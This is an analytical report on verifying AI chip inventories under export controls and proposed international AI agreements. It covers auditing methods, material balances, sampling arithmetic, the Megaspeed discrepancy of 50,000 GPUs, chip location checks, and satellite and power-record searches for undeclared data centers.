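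Individual shipment records can name the chip model, which customs codes can't. C4ADS searched such records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or 0.4% of the gap between China's and Malaysia's figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Some valuable shipments had import values of zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, so comparisons by value would miss them even though they were recorded.

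National shares based on customs data have the same limits. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, moving 660,000 from one country to another would change each country's share by about three percentage points. That would barely change the US share, but it could change China's by a third. Before adding smuggled chips to a customs-based figure for China, an analyst would also need to know how many of them Chinese customs had already recorded.

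## Testing a declared inventory

Customs gaps and indictments suggest that chips have gone missing somewhere. An inspector usually has the narrower job of judging whether a company's list of the AI chips it holds is right. The inspector can visit the data center and look for the listed chips, but that can't show whether the company left any out.

Auditors have the same problem with goods in a warehouse. Financial auditing standards treat completeness and "existence", which is one part of correctness, as separate claims that need separate tests. International Standard on Auditing 501, which covers inventory, describes test counts from the records to the stock and from the stock to the records. To find items missing from both, an auditor has to start with records that somebody else made.

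| Start from | Trace to | Can find | Can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's list | The data center | Listed chips that aren't there | Chips the owner never listed |
| The data center | The owner's list | Unlisted chips at that site | Unlisted chips anywhere else |
| Suppliers' records | The owner's list, then the data center | Chips delivered but not listed, or listed but gone | Chips from other sources, such as second-hand dealers |

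Suppose a company has bought 10,000 chips, lists 9,900 and keeps the other 100 at a second site. An inspector could find every chip on the list, and confirm that every chip in the data center is listed, without discovering the other 100. Comparing the list with the supplier's invoices for 10,000 chips would quickly reveal the gap.

### Serial numbers, confirmations and cut-off dates

Useful outside records include invoices, shipping documents, warranties, insurance policies and loan agreements. Serial numbers are better evidence than totals, because a forgotten rack and a double-counted rack cancel out in a total.

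The Blackwell rack in Shanghai shows how such a trace works. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Chinese company offered the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the loan filing gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database, which identified the maker as Gigabyte and the model as a GB300 NVL72. Gigabyte at first declined to name the buyer or the date of sale. Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia* reports that Gigabyte later traced the rack to its Malaysian customer but could not establish how the equipment reached China.

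Another company disclosed 32 H200 servers at the same site, but International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that the company's documents had no serial numbers. Without them, nobody can trace those servers in the same way. Buyers' records can also help. C4ADS found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutions from July 2025 to January 2026.

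Auditors also ask suppliers to confirm what they delivered, and they write to the supplier directly so that the company under audit can't edit the answer. One letter is rarely enough for AI chips, because Nvidia may know only which server maker bought a chip, and the server maker may know only the first customer. A supplier may also refuse to reply unless a law or contract requires it to, as Gigabyte's first answer shows.

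Auditors check timing separately, with a cut-off test. If a company's list gives its holdings on June 30, the auditor takes the last deliveries before that date and the first ones after it, and checks that the seller and the buyer recorded each in the correct period. A rack that left the server maker on June 28 and arrived on July 9 belonged to one of the two companies at the end of June, but it could easily be on neither list if the seller removes it on dispatch and the buyer adds it on arrival. Chips that move between a company's own sites can be missed or counted twice in the same way, so inspectors should count every site as of one date.

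### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors combine records and counts in a material balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − retirements − physical count

Suppose a data-center operator began the year with 40,000 chips, received 12,000, sold 3,000 and scrapped 500. It should have 48,500. If inspectors count 47,900, 600 are unaccounted for. Perhaps 450 are away for repair and 100 are in a delivery the operator recorded too early, which leaves 50 to explain.

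A balance doesn't reveal chips that are missing from both the receipts and the inspectors' count. If the operator had received another 2,000 chips, left them out of its receipts and put them somewhere the inspectors didn't visit, the difference would still be 600. The figure for receipts therefore has to come from suppliers, not from the operator.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. After the war, its inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret enrichment program. The agency now checks whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. Since 1997, states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

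The IAEA words its yearly conclusions accordingly. For a state with the protocol in force, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, after a broader evaluation that includes looking for undeclared activities. For a state with only the basic comprehensive agreement, it concludes that the *declared* material did. Statements about chips would be much easier to judge if writers made the same distinction between all chips and declared ones.

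Chips are in one respect easier to account for than nuclear material, because they are whole objects with serial numbers. Plutonium moves through a plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the equipment, and every measurement has an error. A plant that handled 8,000 kg a year and measured it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg without any theft, while the IAEA considers about 8 kg enough that the possibility of a bomb can't be excluded. For chips, the difference between the recorded and counted totals should be exactly zero, and any shortfall should be traceable to particular chips. Almost all of the most advanced chips also come from a single manufacturer, TSMC.

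In other ways, chips are harder to verify than nuclear material. Nuclear material gives off radiation, and processing it leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a swab, but a chip in a box gives off nothing. Technicians replace failed GPUs, so a server can keep its serial number while the chips inside it change. Someone in another country can also use a chip remotely while it stays where its owner declared it. No treaty obliges states to declare their chips. However, a missing chip matters less each year as newer models overtake it, unlike missing plutonium.

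### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely have time to check every chip, but a random sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *m* of the chips on an independent list is missing from the site, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the problem is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

If 1% of the declared chips are missing and an inspector checks 299 at random, the chance of finding none missing is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The inspector therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

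| Share of listed chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Checking 299 chips can reveal a 1% shortfall about as well in a list of 2 million chips as in a list of 20,000. But 1% of the longer list is 20,000 chips. Detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from it, or 0.05%, takes about 6,000 checks. Finding all 299 chips makes it unlikely that 1% or more are missing, but doesn't prove that none are.

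All of this depends on drawing the sample from the supplier's list. An inspector who draws 299 chips from the owner's list instead cannot pick a chip that the owner left off, even by checking the whole list. The result would be evidence only that the listed chips exist.

The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately, but in practice chips go missing by the rack. Checking every GPU in five racks of 72 means 360 checks, more than the 299 needed, yet the sample is effectively five racks. If 1% of the racks are missing, checking five at random gives only a 5% chance of noticing. The inspector has to sample 299 racks, but can check just one chip in each.

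### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, is the best public example of a chip fleet being checked against outside records. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation, puts the company's imports at 136,000 GPUs between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. Nvidia had cataloged equipment containing about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg passages quoted by Epoch AI.

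Megaspeed started with no chips and has announced no sales or retirements, so the balance is simple:

0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

The gap is 37% of the known imports, and it could be larger because the import figure is a minimum. At that rate, an inspector who drew chips at random from the delivery records would have needed only seven checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing one. Rechecking all 86,000 GPUs in Nvidia's catalog would have found nothing wrong.

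Bloomberg reported that more than half of the imports were Blackwells, but that Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells in Megaspeed's data centers. If "more than half" refers to the number of chips, at least 68,000 Blackwells arrived and roughly 60,000 or more were not in the data centers, which is more than the entire gap. Both findings can be right only if Nvidia also cataloged at least 10,000 more older chips than the customs records show, or if some of the 86,000 were Blackwells that it saw outside the data centers.

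Megaspeed said it followed all applicable rules, including American export controls. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its visits had confirmed that the GPUs "are where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. An Nvidia official added that the company had inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips matched the number outstanding, which left the discrepancy unexplained.

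| Possible explanation | What supports it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| In storage | Megaspeed bought most of its Nvidia chips in the six weeks before a planned permit rule in May 2025 | Serial numbers in the warehouses |
| At sites Nvidia didn't see | Nvidia could not carry out some inspections | Access, leases and power bills |
| A counting error | The total combines two countries' customs records, so a chip that moved between them could appear twice | Matching the shipments by serial number |
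| Moved to another country | Malaysia is investigating possible re-exports | Malaysian permits, required since July 2025 |
| Diverted to China | Restricted chips turned up at a Shanghai site with links to Megaspeed | Comparing their serial numbers with Megaspeed's deliveries |

A difference in units could also have caused a counting error. If each Blackwell was counted as two GPUs in the import total, as in Jensen Huang's own totals, but as one in Nvidia's catalog, the real imports would be about 102,000 chips and the gap only 16,000. Nothing suggests this happened, but it would be easy to check.

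A company that rushed to buy chips before a rule changed could plausibly have stored them, but Epoch's assumptions imply $5,200 in lost rent per quarter for each idle Blackwell. Leaving 50,000 in boxes would cost about $260 million a quarter, and most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months before Bloomberg's report.

### What came out in 2026

Later disclosures weakened Nvidia's account without settling where the chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". But in December he told a Senate committee that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Mint's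 *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* dates the listing to June 2025, five months before Nvidia publicly vouched for the GPUs. Unless Nvidia got access in the meantime, it was vouching for chips it had not seen, and a financial auditor could not have given a clean opinion on that basis.

The listing also seems inconsistent with the customs records, which show another batch of Blackwells arriving in November 2025. A material balance would need records from the supplier of that batch too.

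At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren rejected Huang's claim to have counted every chip, citing the reports from Shanghai (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those reports support her objection less than they seem to. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted hardware to the Shanghai site, although a company active there confirmed that it was a Megaspeed service provider. Even if the 72-GPU rack had come from Megaspeed, it would account for only 0.14% of the gap.

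Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that the hardware left his country. In November Megaspeed hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs, but it has not disclosed how many it owns or which models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The inventory will be useful only if the lawyers start from the suppliers' delivery records, because starting in Megaspeed's data centers would repeat what Nvidia has already done.

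The law firm will also be counting chips that have probably moved. In April 2026 Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. If that figure is IT power, the capacity could run about 33,000 GB200s or 47,000 H100s.

On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion (Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The listing restricts new purchases but doesn't account for past ones, and as of early December nobody has publicly explained the 50,000 chips. Epoch still seems right to model the number that reached China as anywhere from none to all of them.

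### Keeping the count current

An inventory begins to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. There are several ways to keep it current, and each has a different blind spot:

| Tool | Cost | Main weakness | In place by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-to-site tracking | Low per chip, since makers already record serial numbers | Stops at the first reseller that doesn't pass on its records | Monthly shipment reports for some buyers in five countries |
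| Ownership register | Moderate, mostly paperwork | Relies on owners to report sales, and doesn't show who uses the chips | No general American register |
| Location checks | Low once the software is installed | Can't see chips that are switched off, in boxes or not enrolled | Nvidia has announced a requirement for neoclouds outside the US |
| Customer checks | Low, partly automated | Can't follow the chips after the sale | The November 2026 rule requires some checks on remote users |
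| On-site inspection | High, mostly staff and travel | Covers one site on one day, and the owner may refuse access | Spot checks by US officials; Nvidia has promised checks after delivery |

Huang told senators that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", which is a fair description of why tracking from the factory fails and an argument for a register that follows each resale. Customer checks can also fail at the start. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days, and C4ADS was still trying to work out who ultimately owned the company in September 2026.

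In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests starting with cheap location checks and inspecting when something looks wrong. This approach suits the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has too few staff and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau in fiscal 2027, but Avellar thinks even that would not fully make up for these shortfalls. Independent auditors could do some of the work, though the Bureau has no system for accrediting them. They would be more impartial than Nvidia, which was counting the chips of its own largest customer in Southeast Asia. Owners can deceive any inspector, so a clean inspection is only one piece of evidence.

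Congress and Nvidia have both turned to location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds must have come from no more than about 400 km away. Shanghai is some 3,800 km from Singapore, so a round trip by fiber takes at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a busy network can delay the reply even from a nearby chip.

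The chips that don't reply matter most for judging whether an inventory is complete. If inspectors start with the supplier's serial numbers, they can investigate every chip that doesn't reply, although it may only be broken or waiting in a warehouse. If the operator decides which chips to enroll, the check can miss any chips the operator leaves out, just as a sample from the owner's list can.

Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, has mostly worked in that second way. Customers install it themselves, and Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators can decline. The tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips but confirms identity cryptographically only for the two newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

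On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia had sold about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is less than 1.5% of them, and fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for ignoring it.

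Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are and make chip companies report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

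The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has said Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed this.

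The bill's effect will depend on which method companies use. According to Infobae, the bill would accept inspections, sworn statements by companies, and signals from the chips themselves. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that signals were the cheapest, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade. A sworn statement is still the owner's own list, and a company that chose this method could comply without anyone comparing the list with a supplier's records.

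## Searching for undeclared capacity

An inspector can compare a company's list of chips with its suppliers' records only after learning that the company has chips. Capacity is undeclared if its owner hasn't reported it to whoever is checking. Most of the world's AI compute is undeclared today because few governments ask owners to report it. An agreement that required reporting would need a way to find owners who didn't report, and the obvious first step is to subtract all capacity with a known owner from the world total.

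Chip companies had sold about 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten, who study how to enforce international AI agreements, divide it up using Epoch AI's ownership data:

| Group | H100e | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | The owner |
| China | 1.12 million | The buyer's country |
| Other | 3.36 million | Only that someone bought the chips |

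There seem to be only seven named companies. The five hyperscalers' 71% share is 14.3 million H100e, and adding about 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave brings the total to 15.7 million.

### Why "Other" doesn't mean hidden

Epoch AI uses "Other" for customers that are neither Chinese nor among the largest cloud companies or AI developers. Many of them are easy to identify. Tesla has disclosed its 120,000 H100e and, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is included in "Other" only to keep the charts simple. The category probably also includes neoclouds such as Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius, which publicly seek customers.

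Epoch thinks that neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in this group. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 should have less than 0.85 million H100e between them. After subtracting that amount, Tesla's chips and the 0.66 million H100e that Epoch thinks smugglers took to China, at least 1.7 million H100e remain. Neoclouds in other regions, national AI projects and ordinary businesses could easily own that much without hiding anything.

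Any errors in the shares of Nvidia's sales that Epoch assigns to large customers also affect the remainder. Nvidia made over 60% of the world's compute, or at least 12 million H100e, and the hyperscalers own about 60% of that. If their real share were 57%, about 0.36 million H100e assigned to them would belong in "Other".

Epoch's ownership data don't cover location, and American hyperscalers often build abroad, so knowing who owns chips isn't enough to locate them. Epoch had found 5.2 million H100e at known sites by March 2026, so at least 10.5 million of the 15.7 million had a known owner but no known address. This is a smaller problem for inspectors than for researchers, because inspectors can ask an owner such as Google where its chips are.

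### A million chips or a million H100e

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that most of the 4.5 million outside the named companies could also be traced, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. But the figures they start from are in H100e, not chips, and the difference matters for anyone who uses the limit:

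| What the million is | Chips | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million H100e, all H100s | 1 million | 1 million | 1.45 GW |
| A million H100e, all GB200s | 400,000 | 1 million | 0.84 GW |
| A million GB200s | 1 million | 2.5 million | 2.1 GW |
| A million A100s | 1 million | 0.32 million | 0.93 GW |

Someone who took the limit literally and assumed the chips were Blackwells would allow for two and a half times as much hidden capacity as the data support. Assuming A100s instead would leave out two-thirds of the amount the data support.

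This mistake is common. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues also give Epoch's figure as 20 million chips in their August 2026 news feature, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, and expect 200 million by the end of 2028. If the 200 million is in H100e, that much computing power would require only 80 million Blackwells, or fewer of the chips Nvidia is selling by then.

Even in the right unit, the limit is weak. The one million figure is a judgment about what further tracing could achieve, not a calculation. It also assumes that capacity with a known owner can't be hidden, but a known company could leave some of its chips out of a declaration, perhaps with its government's help. The total is a year old, and rough estimates put it at 32 to 33 million H100e by mid-2026. If 5% were still unaccounted for, the limit would be about 1.6 million.

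The limit applies to all the missing chips together, so it is too generous for any single site. A site with a million H100e would be almost as large as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which is plainly visible from space.

### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, and that detection gets much harder below that. The reason is cooling:

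| Site | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | A lot, if the building is small |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Little, since hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | Not at all, since 43% of American commercial buildings have it |

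A 10-megawatt data center needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. Just 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a good clue that it is a data center.

The 10-megawatt figure comes mainly from one test of an image classifier for recognizing data centers, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, among sites whose power was known, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below. But only four sites were below 10 megawatts, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

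Four sites are too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A classifier that detects half of small sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

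False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose a country has 500 data centers above 10 megawatts and a million other large buildings. A classifier that found all 500 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce 10,500 candidates, about 95% of which would be false alarms.

The limit is also a limit on heat, so the amount of computing that fits under it depends on the chip. Ten megawatts of IT power can run H100s worth about 6,900 H100e or GB200s worth about 12,000. The gap is wider for serving AI agents. On Epoch's inference index, 10 megawatts of GB300s can in theory do the work of about 36,000 H200s. Epoch expects Nvidia's next system, the VR200, to be worth another 2.2 times as much per chip, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. A site small enough to escape notice can therefore do more computing every year.

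Chinese chips are easier to find in this respect. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical buildings. They judged one zone unlikely to house AI chips because it had far fewer cooling towers. They estimated the IT power of four buildings in the other zones at 286 megawatts. Signs that three of the four were running included vapor above a cooling tower and blurred fans.

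Cottier and Bye estimate that these three hold 81,000 H100e. If the four buildings are about the same size, that is 380 H100e per megawatt. At that density, a 10-megawatt site full of Huawei's chips would have fewer than 4,000 H100e. But they inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, and their 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Public lists omit many sites that satellites could find. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that data centers under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. For sites between 10 and 100 megawatts, the main obstacle is probably having so many buildings to check.

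### Power records and demand

Electricity records can narrow the search, because a data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. If 2% of the 10,000 wrongly flagged buildings in the example had a large, steady load, checking utilities' records would cut the false alarms to 200.

Power records alone are much less useful. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of them probably run ordinary servers. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw power steadily, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of these mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A search for sites drawing one megawatt would also turn up large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. The method also depends on utilities handing over their records, which a government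 trying to hide computing capacity could prevent.

Another approach is to check whether a country has declared enough chips to run the AI services its people use. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate implies that China needs at least 558,000 H100e installed. That is about half of the 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to Chinese buyers, so China could omit the other half from a declaration without failing this test. Compute rented abroad would weaken the test further, since it serves some of the same users.

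### Estimating what two lists both miss

If two people search for data centers separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many sites both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose the first list has 200 sites, the second has 150, and 60 are on both. The second list includes 60 of the first list's 200 sites, so it seems to find 30% of what exists. If its 150 sites are 30% of the total, the total is 500:

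estimated total = sites on first list × sites on second list ÷ sites on both

The two lists name 290 different sites, and an estimated 210 or so are on neither, for a total of about 500. Allowing only for chance, the total could be anywhere from about 420 to 580.

The method works only if being on one list makes a site no more likely to be on the other. Lists compiled from the same news reports don't meet this condition, because a site that makes the news ends up on both. If that raised the overlap from 60 to 100, the estimate would fall to 300, although the real total was still 500. The researchers would think they had found most of the sites when half were still missing.

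Two truly separate searches can fail in the same way if large sites are easier to find. Suppose each search independently finds 90% of large sites and 10% of small ones:

| | Real number | On each list | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 100 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Small sites | 400 | 40 | 4 | 400 |
| All sites together | 500 | 130 | 85 | 199 |

Estimating the two sizes separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for small sites then depends on only four sites that appear on both lists. With an overlap of two it would be 800, and with eight it would be 200. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the two lists in the first example used different names for ten of the shared sites, the overlap would appear to be 50 and the estimated total would be 600.

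This method would work poorly on today's public lists, because they draw on much the same news reports and on one another. Comparing lists also cannot count the sites that Epoch warns are too obscure to appear in any news, rumor or database.

A better pair of sources would be a utility's register of large customers and the delivery addresses in chip suppliers' records, since neither depends on publicity. They would still give a number of sites rather than chips. The missing sites are probably smaller than the known ones, so multiplying their number by the average capacity of a known site would overstate the missing capacity.

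### How proposed agreements would search

Researchers have proposed several international agreements or verification systems for AI that would need to find undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this search as one of four checks a verifier must make. The other three are that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, and that known data centers did no undeclared work. A cheater will try to get past whichever check is weakest. If those three checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the search for hidden chips only 30% of the time, the whole system would catch a cheater only about 30% of the time.

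They also divide undeclared clusters into those at separate sites and those inside data centers the verifier already knows about. Satellites are of little use for finding the second kind, because the building is already known.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes the strictest proposal. Its draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban any group of chips above 16 H100e outside monitored sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also review a report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, which covers verification methods and sets no threshold.

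| Proposal | Applies to | How it would find undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips | Random checks on chips from factory to disposal, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence; satellites as a supplement |
| Harack and colleagues | No set amount | Chip registry, factory inspections, satellite and aerial images, power records, whistleblowers, interviews |
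| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100e | Supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, intelligence, power records, surprise inspections, whistleblowers |

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include a registry of where chips are, six would use satellites, and two have no method for finding hidden capacity.

Baker and colleagues describe their methods as largely independent. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would find it. But whistleblower programs and interviews depend on staff being willing to talk, so they could easily fail together. Both are weaker at small sites, where fewer people know about the cluster.

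A search will also turn up many unclear cases, such as a building that has the right cooling but whose owner won't explain it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then move to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. The verifier would demand a pause in the site's work or impose partial penalties only after these steps.

### Thresholds below what satellites can see

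Two other proposals in the comparison set limits on computing speed. Both have a lower limit, above which owners need a license, and a higher one that nobody may exceed. The ranges below depend on whether the limits refer to 8-bit or 16-bit operations:

| Proposal | Monitored or licensed above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No limit on speed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 51–101 H100s | 5,100–10,100 H100s |
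| *Keep the Future Human* | 510–1,010 H100s | 50,500–101,000 H100s |

Only the highest of these limits is safely above the 10,000 H100e or so that satellites can reliably find. Even at that limit, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

A cluster at Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times too small for satellites to detect. They set the limit this low because they want to monitor any training run above 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s working at 40% of their peak 16-bit rate would reach that in 18 days, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴, the level the agreement would ban. A limit of 1,000 H100s would be much easier to enforce, but a hidden cluster just below it could reach the banned level in about a month.

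### Track the chips or look for the buildings?

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Chip production is easy to watch because very few companies can make advanced chips, but secret data centers may be hard to find. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a violation may not need a large building. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

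Baker and colleagues broadly agree. They prefer to account for AI chips rather than electricity because electricity has many other uses. They would use sampling to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, perhaps with an exemption for small users.

Koopmanschap and Barten emphasize the search more. In their view, chip production is concentrated enough that governments could track every new chip, or halt production if tracking failed. Neither measure would account for chips that buyers already have. Owners would declare most of these, but someone would have to find the rest, and Koopmanschap and Barten think this search is the part of the system most likely to fail as thresholds drop. They don't conclude that research should focus on it, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

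The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because tracking suits future chips and searching is mainly for old ones. Suppliers' records can also help inspectors find old chips, since they may include an address to visit, which is a much better start than a satellite image of an unfamiliar building.

How long the search matters depends partly on chip production. The capacity of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that growth continued after tracking began, chips sold before then would make up 38% of world capacity after one year and 15% after two. A hidden cluster would be as powerful as before but fall further behind the best declared ones. If an agreement froze chip production, as some of these proposals might, the older chips would remain most of the world's supply, and finding the hidden ones would matter for as long as they worked.
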